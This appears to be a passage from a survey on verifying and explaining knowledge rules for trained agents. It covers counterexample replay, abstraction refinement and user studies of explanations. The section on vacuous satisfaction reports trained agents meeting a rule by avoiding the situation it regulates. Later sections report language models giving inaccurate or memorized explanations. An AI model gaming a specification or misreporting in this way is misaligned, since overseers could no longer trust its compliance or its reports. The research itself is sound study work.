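| Value of entering an empty room | 1 | 2 |
| Value of entering an occupied room | −10 | −1 |

After "noise, quiet", entering has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 under interpretation 1 and 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 under interpretation 2. Entering is therefore the best choice under both interpretations, as are the robot's actual actions after the other readings. Under interpretation 1, the robot tries hard to avoid disturbing people but has a false model of how they move, while under interpretation 2, it understands the room well but doesn't much mind disturbing people. An engineer would repair these faults differently but can't tell from the network's memory or actions which one is present.

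Biehl and Virgo accept this kind of dependence on interpretation, since they propose using "agent" to mean the machine together with its decision problem. Their conditions still rule out some interpretations. Interpretation 2 would fail if the network remembered only the latest reading, because the same memory state would have to represent both a 0% and a 50% chance that someone was there. The conditions also require exact Bayesian updating, which a trained network may only approximate.

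### An experiment that could favour one choice

An experiment can test whether the network's actions depend on the distinctions that a definition draws. Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, provide a useful measure, although they studied how people explain behaviour. They showed 41 participants animations of a player looking for keys hidden in boxes, and asked them to rank statements about the player's beliefs. For each statement, they used a model of the player to calculate

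P(the player acts differently | do(belief = false)),

where "do" means changing the belief directly. They combined this with the probability that the player would take the same actions if the belief were true, and with how normal it was to hold the belief. The combined score had a correlation of 0.81 with people's rankings, compared with 0.36 for a measure of whether the statement was accurate. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen plausible statements, which probably made accuracy less useful for telling them apart. The result shows which beliefs people find natural to mention, not which ones a network has.

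For a trained network, one can make the changes directly:

1. Choose pairs of histories that end with the same reading but support different conclusions about the room, such as "quiet, quiet" and "noise, quiet".
2. Run the network on both and compare its actions. Continue with identical readings, in case the difference affects a later decision.
3. If the actions differ, find the part of the memory that carries the earlier reading and apply the same test as for a stored belief, by swapping in the value from the other history.
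4. Increase small differences in memory gradually until the action changes, to find out how large a difference the network responds to.

If the earlier reading never changes an action, perfect recall and exact equality draw distinctions that don't affect the network's behaviour. Grouping memories by the actions they lead to would then better explain why the robot entered. If the earlier reading does change the action, the local state has to include it. The third step matters because an early noise might affect the action without serving as evidence about the room, for example by making the robot wait longer. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on an agent checked against a rule about knowledge.

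The result wouldn't justify using the same local state for every rule. Suppose the robot must not know whether a particular person was at home, and its network stores this information but never acts on it. The experiment would support leaving the information out of an explanation of the robot's movements. But exact equality is safer for the privacy rule, because someone who copied the robot's memory could still recover the information.

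## Does the counterexample show what the trained agent really does?

A counterexample that is correct for the model may not hold for the real robot. Suppose the checker reports that a trained robot breaks the rule in run 4, with run 2 as the alternative situation. An engineer recreates run 4 by putting a fan in an empty room. If the robot stays outside, the counterexample is spurious, meaning the real system can't produce it. If the robot goes in, the engineer still has to find out whether run 2 can happen, because run 4 breaks the rule only if run 2 is possible.

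### Where a mismatch can enter

The model of the environment is the most obvious source of error. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that most methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, while real systems face disturbances and changing conditions.

Sensors are especially hard to model. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) study an aeroplane that taxis using a camera and a vision network. They consider the camera, the network and the changing light difficult, if not impossible, to model precisely, so they model only the controller and the aircraft's motion. They first check the controller under perfect perception, where every estimate equals the true state, to find errors unrelated to the camera.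 Then they compute which sequences of position estimates would keep the aircraft on the taxiway.

We would learn little about a knowledge rule from this first check. If the robot's estimate always matched the room, the robot would know the room was clear whenever it was, and "enter only if you know" would reduce to "never enter an occupied room".

Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, instead learn a simple model of perception from failures in a driving simulator and use it to design controllers that tolerate perception errors. They don't aim to guarantee that the model covers every error, and they declare success when a fixed number of search steps finds no further failure. This is reasonable for designing a controller, but a knowledge check on such a model would omit any perception error that the search missed, and that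 error may be the alternative situation that shows the robot lacks the knowledge.

The model of the policy can also be wrong. An extracted automaton may choose different actions from the network, as the low fidelity of some summary graphs showed. Encoding the network itself avoids this, but a coarse approximation of a recurrent network's memory creates a similar problem. According to Marzari and colleagues, the memory states that real histories produce form a highly structured set. Standard approximations also include states that no history produces, and cannot distinguish the two. A counterexample may then depend on a memory state that the network never reaches.

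A mismatch in the local state is harder to notice because the agent may really take every action in the counterexample. For example, Policy B can produce both run 1 and run 2, and it fails under latest-reading knowledge even though the robot distinguishes them.

Finally, the specification may not express what people care about. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a room counts as occupied when a person is in the doorway. A policy can also satisfy the formula without ever doing what the formula was meant to regulate.

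### Extra situations and missing situations

Let R be the set of situations that can really occur and M the set in the model, and suppose that the local states are right. If M contains all of R and some impossible situations as well, the agent has more possibilities to rule out. So in any real situation, for a plain fact p,

K p is true in M ⟹ K p is true in R,

but the converse can fail. The model credits the agent with too little knowledge. For the rule "act only if you know", this can cause false alarms, but the check never misses a real violation, because the actual situation and its alternative are both still in M.

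If M contains only some of R, as when an analyst builds it from sampled runs, the agent appears to know more than it does. Any violation found in M is real, because both the situation and its alternative occurred, but the check misses violations whose alternative nobody recorded.

A secrecy rule requires an agent not to know something, so the same errors have the opposite effect. The table uses perfect-recall knowledge and the privacy rule that when the robot decides, it must not know that the room is empty.

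| Error in the model | "Enter only if you know that the room is clear" | "Do not know that the room is empty" |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an impossible run in which a person is present and both readings are quiet | Policy B seems to break the rule in run 1 | Hides the real leak in run 1 |
| Leaves out run 2 | Policy A seems to obey the rule | Reports a leak in run 4 that isn't real |

The reversal is only partial. An impossible situation can itself look like a leak, and a sample can miss a real leak by leaving out the run where it occurs. Both kinds of model can therefore err in either direction on secrecy rules, whereas each errs in only one direction on "act only if you know".

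*Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that reads a system's observed runs one after another and looks for verdicts that no later run can overturn. A rule that an agent must know a fact fails as soon as the tool sees two runs that the agent can't tell apart, with the fact false in the second. Later runs can't reverse this verdict, because both runs remain possible. But if the rule holds for all the runs seen so far, the next run may still refute it.

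Observation may never establish that a secrecy rule holds or that it is violated, because a later run can supply the missing alternative or be a new leak. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) calls a property non-monitorable if no finite observation can lead to a conclusive verdict.

One way around this is to adopt a stricter rule. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) considers the rule from Coenen and colleagues' main example, that equal public inputs must give equal public outputs. Two runs are enough to refute it. For example, the public input might be 1 in both runs, while the public output is 1 when the secret is 1 and 0 when the secret is 0. These runs show that the output varied, but they don't prove that an observer knows the secret, because a third run might produce the same output with a different secret.

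### Testing a counterexample that contains knowledge steps

Analysts often simplify a model deliberately and then have to check whether its counterexamples are real. *Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies* (Koleini, Ritter and Ryan, 2013) shows how to do this when the rule mentions knowledge. Its main example is a system for reviewing conference papers. Alice, who has submitted a paper, can see how many papers each reviewer has. She can also see which papers a reviewer has, except her own. If the system shows that Bob has five papers but lists only four, she knows that he is reviewing hers.

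They simplify the system by hiding variables. States that differ only in the hidden variables merge into one abstract state, and the abstract model allows every step that at least one of the merged states allows. An agent's local state also loses its hidden variables. Koleini and colleagues prove that if a rule quantifies only over all paths and never negates K, and the simplified model satisfies it, then the full system satisfies it too. If the simplified model violates the rule, the counterexample may be spurious. It is real only if one can choose a state of the full system for each abstract state in such a way that:

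- each step in time is a step that the full system can take;
- for each indistinguishability step, the agent has the same local state in both of the chosen states;
- each alternative situation is reachable from an initial state of the full system.

An ordinary counterexample has to meet only the first condition. The other two matter because the simplification can create an alternative, either by hiding the variable that distinguished the situations or by allowing an impossible path to the alternative.

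The algorithm follows each branch of the counterexample and keeps the set of all full-system states that fit so far. At a time step, it moves to the possible successors of those states. At an indistinguishability step, it first computes the states reachable along the path to the alternative, then keeps those whose local state matches that of a state in the current set. If the set becomes empty, the counterexample is spurious.

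But checking the branches one at a time isn't enough. Suppose the rule is that whenever the robot enters, either it knows that the room is clear or the door stays open behind it. The robot follows policy A and remembers both readings, and the door closes only in run 1. This robot obeys the rule, since it knows in run 1 that the room is clear, and the door stays open in the other runs. If we hide the first reading, runs 1 and 4 merge into a single situation in which the robot is about to enter an empty room, and the counterexample has two branches from there. In one, the door closes, as it does after run 1. The other leads to the person in run 2, whom the actual robot can't rule out in run 4. So each branch matches something true of the actual robot, but the robot is never in a situation that has both.

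Koleini and colleagues give an abstract example with this structure. They go back along each branch, record which full-system states could have led to its end, and then intersect these sets wherever branches share an abstract state. Here the sets are {run 1} and {run 4}, so the intersection is empty and the counterexample is spurious. They prove that the complete test accepts a counterexample exactly when the full system has a corresponding one.

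When the test rejects a counterexample, the tool finds where the chain broke, restores hidden variables that would have prevented the break, and checks again. This process must end because the system is finite, and at worst the tool restores all of it. One rule checked was that an author can always work out who is reviewing the paper once all papers have reviewers. Checking it took 6,546 seconds on the full model and 174 seconds with twelve rounds of refinement.

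The procedure isn't fully automatic for the more natural rule that the author must never find out. Hiding part of an author's local state makes the author seem to know less, so the rule may hold in the simplified system but fail in the real one. When that happens, the model checker returns no counterexample to test. Koleini and colleagues' tool then prompts the user to choose which of the author's hidden variables to restore, and continues until it finds a real violation or has restored all of them.

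### Refining the formula instead of the model

In 2016, Cimatti, Gario and Tonetta, in *A Lazy Approach to Temporal Epistemic Logic Model Checking*, left the model unchanged and simplified the rule. Their K depends on the current observation, but the model can store the last few observations and include them in it. Suppose the robot follows policy B and the model stores both readings. The check could then go as follows:

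1. Replace "K clear" with a placeholder ρ, which the checker may make true or false in any state. The rule becomes G(enter → ρ), which is ordinary temporal logic.
2. The checker finds a counterexample, namely run 1 with ρ false when the robot enters.
3. Ask whether the room is clear in every reachable state with the readings "quiet, quiet". It is, so the robot knows that the room is clear and ρ should have been true. The counterexample is spurious.
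4. Add the lemma "after quiet, quiet, ρ is true" and check again. Policy B enters only after these readings, so the rule holds.

With policy A, the checker could also return run 4 with ρ false. The query for "noise, quiet" would find the motionless person in run 2, which would confirm the counterexample.

The checker has the advantage of working out what the agent knows only after observations that matter to the rule. With a limit of one hour per problem, it solved all 118 finite-state problems, while MCMAS ran out of time on 20 and MCK on 66. It also handles some systems with infinitely many states, such as a model of batteries and sensors with real-valued variables.

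Since the query covers every reachable state with the same observation, the method also works for secrecy rules. In one example, people cast votes that can be any whole number from 0 up, and a jury sees only the total. The rule is that the jury must not know how the first person voted. It fails in the corner case where the total is 0, because everyone must then have voted 0. The tool learns the lemma that the jury knows the first person's vote when the total and the jury's guess are both 0, which is also a good explanation of the leak.

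However, the query examines the model, so its answer is only as accurate as the model. The query prevents mistakes about what the agent knows given a set of reachable states, but not mistakes about which states are reachable. Neither Cimatti and colleagues nor Koleini and colleagues applied their methods to a trained network.

### Replaying both runs on the trained agent

The three conditions of Koleini and colleagues translate quite directly into a test of a trained robot. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a knowledge rule, but it would go like this:

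1. Set up the starting conditions of the actual run, start the network with its normal initial memory, and let it act. Record every reading, action and memory state.
2. Do the same for the alternative run, to show that it can happen.
3. Compare the robot's local states at the two moments that the counterexample links, using the definition from the original check. This may mean comparing the latest readings, the whole sequences or the memory.
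4. Confirm that the robot is about to enter in the first run and that the room is occupied in the second.

The engineer has to run the network from the start, because a test that loads the memory state from the counterexample can't detect whether any history produces that state. The readings should also come from the room or a good simulator. Feeding the network the readings listed in the counterexample tests the model of the policy but not the model of the environment. If the policy or the environment involves chance, a single attempt may fail even though the run is possible, so the engineer has to repeat the test or hold the random choices fixed.

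When a replay fails, the first difference suggests where the model is wrong:

| First difference | Likely source |
|---|---|
| The readings differ although the robot has acted as predicted | Environment or sensor model |
| The readings agree but the action differs | Model of the policy |
| Readings and actions match each run, but the two local states differ | Local state |
| Nothing differs, but nobody regards the result as a failure | Specification |

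A failed replay doesn't rule out the violation, though. An abstract counterexample may represent thousands of concrete ones, and the engineer has tried only one. A person standing a metre further to the left might produce the readings in the counterexample. Koleini and colleagues' algorithm avoids this problem by keeping every state that fits, but in a real room or a large simulator the engineer would have to search for a state that does.

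A successful replay proves that the robot was ignorant, because both runs happened and its local state was the same in both. As Beutner and colleagues argue, nothing observed later can change that. The replay also shows that the robot itself took the actions in the counterexample. But a faithful explanation must also match what the action depended on, which replay alone can't show.

Replay can't confirm knowledge in the same way. Suppose the robot hears "quiet, quiet" in 1,000 test runs and the room is empty every time. With 95% confidence, this shows only that the chance of someone being there after such readings is below about 0.3%, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If a visitor in soft shoes goes unheard once in 10,000 visits, the robot doesn't know that the room is clear, and the test would probably not reveal this.

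Two replayed runs can therefore show that the robot breaks the rule "enter only if you know", but showing that it obeys the rule requires a proof about a model that includes at least everything that can really happen. For a secrecy rule, showing that there is a leak requires such a proof, while one replayed alternative run is enough to show that a suspected leak isn't real.

### Policies that satisfy the rule by never acting

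If the check finds no counterexample, the robot may still not have learned the behavior the rule was meant to produce. A robot that never enters any room satisfies "enter only if you know that the room is clear", regardless of its sensors and memory. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. It is a risk when engineers retrain a policy until the counterexamples disappear.

A study from September 2026, Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, measured how often trained agents do this. One of the tasks was a version of FrozenLake, a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani added two marked squares, "act" and "reset", and used the rule

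F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

The last part of the formula requires an agent that visits "act" to visit "reset" later. One eight-move path to the goal satisfies the formula by visiting "act" and then "reset". Another path of the same length also satisfies it, but avoids "act" and so needs no reset.

To distinguish them, Bacchiani asks whether a successful run would still satisfy the formula if "reset" could never be true. If it would, the reset requirement made no difference in that run. A policy's vacuity score is the proportion of its successful runs in which the requirement made no difference. The study compared each policy's score with the average for policies that did about as well on both the formula and the task.

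Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of three kinds of reward:

| Reward | Mean difference in vacuity from comparable policies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paid only at the end, if the run satisfied the formula | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 |
| Paid for the task alone | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 |
| Also paid for progress towards satisfying the formula | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |

With the first reward, 44 of the 50 agents scored above their comparison group. So, at least in this task, training an agent directly to satisfy a formula made it more likely to avoid the situation the formula was about. In a version of the standard Taxi task, the agent had to return to a certain place if it ever triggered a maintenance warning, and no trained agent ever triggered one.

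These environments are small enough to compute the best policies exactly, and the agents learned tables of values, not neural networks. The FrozenLake result is the only one of its kind in the study. In a delivery task with 300 policies, vacuity varied from policy to policy, but not systematically with the reward. The formulas don't mention knowledge, but the test is easy to apply to the robot. If we replace "K clear" with "false", the rule becomes "never enter". A policy that satisfies this stricter rule was never tested on what it knew. Policy B enters in run 1, so it fails the stricter rule, and its success on the original rule isn't vacuous.

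Bacchiani proves that retraining the robot with the weaker rule "never enter an occupied room" and comparing the results can be a misleading test of whether the knowledge rule shaped its training. If some policy always satisfies the knowledge rule, it also always satisfies the weaker one, so it is optimal for both when the reward depends only on satisfying the rule. Any difference between the two robots could then arise because training happened to find different optimal policies.

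Bacchiani's practical advice is to prefer policies that exercise the requirement, and to add test scenarios that force its trigger to occur. For the robot, an engineer could also add a second rule,

G(K clear → enter),

which requires the robot to enter whenever it knows that the room is clear. Under perfect recall, policy B satisfies both rules, and a robot that never enters breaks the second one in run 1. Under latest-reading knowledge, the robot with the microphone never knows that the room is clear, so staying outside forever satisfies both. The second rule is also harder to check. A counterexample to it depends on the claim that the robot knew the room was clear and stayed out, which replaying runs can't confirm, so the engineer would need a query like that of Cimatti and colleagues, covering every reachable situation with the same readings.

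## Do readers draw the right conclusion from a counterexample?

An engineer who has replayed runs 1 and 2 on the trained robot and confirmed the counterexample can still misread it. Under latest-reading knowledge, the counterexample shows that the robot went into an empty room without knowing it was empty. The engineer may think the person in run 2 was there during run 1, or that there was no violation because the room was empty. They may also order a better microphone when the robot only had to use a reading it already had.

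A complete counterexample may be enough of an explanation, or someone may have to pick out the cause. That depends partly on what readers conclude from the counterexample. Experiments could answer this, but researchers have run very few.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

*A Systematic Literature Review on Counterexample Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2021) covers 116 publications selected after a search in February 2021. Of these, 54 present the counterexample as a diagram, 35 as an edited trace and 17 in words. The other ten use tables, five of them with diagrams as well. LTL is the most common logic, used in 31 publications. Ten use CTL, three more use both, and one uses CTLK.

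Of the 97 publications with an evaluation, only 6 include a user study, although 51 set out to assess effectiveness. Most researchers apply their method to an example and report the result. In one of the user studies, 17 developers spent longer analysing original counterexamples than shortened ones. This supports the common assumption that shorter is better, but people can analyse a counterexample faster without understanding it better. Leaving out the path to the alternative situation also shortens a counterexample to a knowledge rule, but the reader needs that path.

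A clear picture can also mislead. Kaleeswaran and colleagues describe a railway signalling group that decided not to animate its counterexamples, because viewers would have seen two trains on the same segment of track and might have wrongly assumed that this was the error. An animation of run 2 could have a similar effect, because a robot walking in on a person is much more striking than a robot that lacks evidence in run 1.

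### Engineers at Bosch

The most detailed test of readers comes from the same group. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023), in *A user study for evaluation of formal verification results and their explanation*, surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch and then ran an experiment with 13 who had some knowledge of formal methods. The task was to find out why the requirements for a system's components didn't add up to the requirement for the whole system. It had three stages:

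1. In the pretest, participants worked from the model checker's raw output for a simple airbag system. It consisted of the violated formula, with the inconsistent requirements highlighted, and a counterexample.
2. They watched a video about the researchers' explanation method.
3. In the posttest, they worked from an explanation of a fault in an electronic power steering system. It listed the inconsistent requirements in language close to English, named the components, highlighted the faulty states and variables, and described the expected behaviour.

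| Participants, out of 13 | Raw output (airbag) | Explanation (steering) |
|---|---|---|
| Thought they had understood the output or explanation | 6 | 12 |
| Identified all the inconsistent requirements | 4 | 9 |
| Gave the correct reason for the inconsistency | 4 | 11 |
| Proposed a correct fix | 4 | 9 |

These are large improvements, and most participants considered the steering system difficult, while few said the same of the airbag. But there was no control group, and everyone saw the raw output first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Kaleeswaran and colleagues chose this design because they didn't expect to find the 30 to 40 suitable engineers that a proper experiment would need. Even with 13, they could have given about half of them the explanation first. The explanation also listed the inconsistent requirements that participants were then asked to identify, so that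 question partly tested whether they had read the explanation.

The gap between how many participants thought they understood and how many found a correct fix is probably more informative than the improvement. Twelve participants thought they had understood the explanation, but only nine found a correct fix, so at least three of the twelve did not. With the raw output, at least two of the six who thought they had understood it did not find a correct fix. Researchers would miss this if they only asked readers whether an explanation is clear.

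The results support selecting the relevant parts of a counterexample rather than printing all of it, at least for LTL rules about components. They provide little evidence about Busard and Pecheur's trees, because the raw output contained only a single run, with no labels connecting it to the formula.

### Showing what is missing

A counterexample shows a case in which the premises hold but the conclusion doesn't. Abduction instead names a fact that, if added to the premises, would make the conclusion follow. *In the Heart of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for ontologies, which are collections of logical statements about a subject. Suppose an ontology lists only vegetarian ingredients for a pizza Margherita and defines a vegetarian product as one whose ingredients are all vegetarian. It doesn't follow that the pizza is vegetarian. A counterexample would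 be a Margherita that also has ham on it. Abduction would supply the statement that a Margherita has no ingredients besides those listed.

In Borgwardt and colleagues' first experiment, 63 students saw counterexamples, abduction or no explanation, and then judged whether similar statements followed. The mean scores out of 24 were 21.5, 20.8 and 21.2, and the differences weren't statistically significant. This isn't good evidence that the methods are equally useful, because the researchers had calculated that they needed 158 participants to detect a medium-sized effect, and the questions were so easy that students did well without any explanation.

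They also interviewed 18 users of Protégé, an ontology editor, who had to repair an ontology so that a missing statement would follow. Ten preferred abduction and six preferred counterexamples. Most found each better than nothing (16 for abduction and 15 for counterexamples).

"The robot doesn't know that the room is clear" also means that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. The robot's local state and the facts about which runs are possible don't imply that the room is clear, and run 2 is the counterexample. For run 1, abduction could produce "the robot would know that the room is clear if it also took into account that the first reading was quiet". This seems easier to act on than a pair of runs, because it suggests giving the robot a memory.

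But the preference for abduction may not carry over to the robot. The Protégé users had to make the missing statement follow, which suits a method that proposes additions. The robot's rule requires knowledge only when the robot enters, so a designer can also repair a violation by keeping the robot outside. In run 4 under perfect recall, the missing fact is that the noise came from a fan, which the microphone can't detect. Policy B solves the problem by keeping the robot out, a repair that abduction would not suggest.

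Some additions would also be false, such as the statement that people never stand still. Adding it would only delete run 2 from the robot's model and hide the violation. Abduction for knowledge rules should therefore be limited to true facts that the agent could observe or remember.

Someone reading about run 1 can see that the room is empty but has to ignore that when judging what the robot knows. Keeping these two points of view apart may be the hardest part of reading a counterexample about knowledge, and the ontology tasks didn't require readers to do it.

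### Turning counterexamples into prose

The safest way to put a counterexample into words is to fill in a template. *A Language for Explaining Counterexamples* (Moreira and Campos, 2024) does this for CTL rules. In its example, a washing machine's error code must be 0 unless the machine is in its error state. The counterexample shows an overloaded machine entering the error state with code 4. Someone removes part of the load, and the machine then checks its door with the code still at 4. The template finds the state where the code is not 0 and the machine is not in its error state, and reports the values there.

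The program copies these values from the counterexample, so they can't be made up. If no template fits the rule, however, the user gets only a message that no pattern matches. Counterexamples to "act only if you know" always have the same parts, so a template for them would be easy to write: "In run 1 the robot entered after the reading 'quiet', but the same reading occurs in run 2, where the room is occupied."

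A language model can write about any failure and answer follow-up questions, but it may get the facts wrong. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, measured how often this happens by grading models' answers against exact results from Storm. The questions covered facts that an explanation depends on, such as which action is best, which of two states is safer, and whether a set of states contains a dead end, meaning a state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. Gross and Spieker used seven environments and up to 20 deliberately difficult test cases for each kind of question.

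| Answers from | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, a reasoning model | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 |
| Random guessing | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 |

Scores varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on a puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, but only 0.59 on scheduling jobs, where random guessing scored 0.53. The dead-end questions were the hardest kind, averaging 0.59 across all the models and the random guesser. Explanations of knowledge may also be hard to follow, since finding an alternative situation also means searching a set of states for one with a particular property.

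Gross and Spieker tested facts about the best possible behaviour in each environment, not about what a particular trained policy does. They regard getting these facts right as necessary for a faithful explanation, but it isn't sufficient, because a model could know the best action and still wrongly explain why the agent chose a different one.

The river puzzle is famous, so Qwen3.5 may have remembered the solution. To study this problem, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues collected 91 failures of trained agents in Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander and asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 to explain them (*Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, 2026). For Lunar Lander, they also tried removing the game's name and reversing the order of the numbers that describe each state. The explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 then became less correct but no less helpful or concise, while DeepSeek-R1's became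 more correct.

This suggests that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 relied partly on memorized knowledge of the game. GPT-5 scored the explanations, including its own, and one of the researchers checked the scores, so comparisons between the models are uncertain. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may do better. The result still shows that an explanation can become less accurate without becoming less readable.

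### Checking each claim against the agent

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a language model's draft explanation into claims and tests the doubtful ones on the trained policy. Suppose one claim is that the agent made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. The system can remove the iron from the state and run the policy again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the system deletes or rewrites the claim.

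They tested it on 41 questions about three policies in Crafter, a game of exploring and gathering resources. They scored each explanation by having a language model use it to predict what the policy would do in five altered states, then running the policy to test the predictions. The predictions were correct 46% of the time with the checks and 17% without them. Asking the language model to reflect on its own draft raised the lower figure only to 18%. The best competing method, a display of the analysis tools' outputs, reached 20%.

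A language model also rated how informative the explanations were, and the average was 0.90 both with and without the checks. Readers who judged explanations the same way would have no reason to prefer the more accurate ones. The faithfulness scores are also flawed because each explanation determines its own test, so one that makes only simple claims may get an easier test.

Extending this to knowledge would take more than running the policy on edited states. Checking the sentence "the robot thought that the room was empty and went in, although it couldn't have known" would require replaying the run, testing for a stored belief and finding an alternative situation.

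### What a study of knowledge counterexamples would have to measure

None of these experiments used a knowledge operator. The Bosch engineers worked with LTL, the students and Protégé users worked with a logic for ontologies, and Gross and Spieker's models worked with probabilities of reaching states. Kim and colleagues include the question of whether an agent would change its plan if it "knew where a diamond is", but their system answers this kind of question by editing the state, without defining what the agent knows.

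A study of knowledge counterexamples would have to find out which mistakes readers make. For policy A under latest-reading knowledge, readers could see runs 1 and 2 and answer questions like these:

| Question | Correct answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Was anyone in the room when the robot entered in run 1? | No | The reader has mixed up the two runs |
| Did the robot break the rule in run 1? | Yes | The reader thinks the rule only forbids entering occupied rooms |
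| Would the robot have known that the room was clear in run 1 if its local state had included both readings? | Yes | The reader doesn't see how knowledge depends on the local state |
| Would the robot enter after "noise, quiet"? | Yes | The reader has misunderstood the policy |

Readers should also propose a repair, which the researchers could add to the model before checking the model again. The second check would grade the repair exactly, as Storm graded the language models' answers, and would show whether the reader had merely stopped the robot from ever entering.

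The study should include some incorrect counterexamples, such as ones where the alternative situation is unreachable. If they were all correct, the study couldn't distinguish readers who checked them from readers who believed everything. It should also record how confident readers are in each answer, since the Bosch results suggest that they will sometimes be confident and mistaken.

To settle the disagreement about explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign each reader one of four explanations: a single run, a complete pair of runs, a pair with the causes marked, or a sentence naming the missing information. If the effect were the same size, four groups would require more than the 158 participants that Borgwardt and colleagues needed for three. The robot's two short runs may also be too easy to reveal any difference, so the study should include rules requiring an agent to eventually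 come to know something, because counterexamples to these rules can have dozens of branches.
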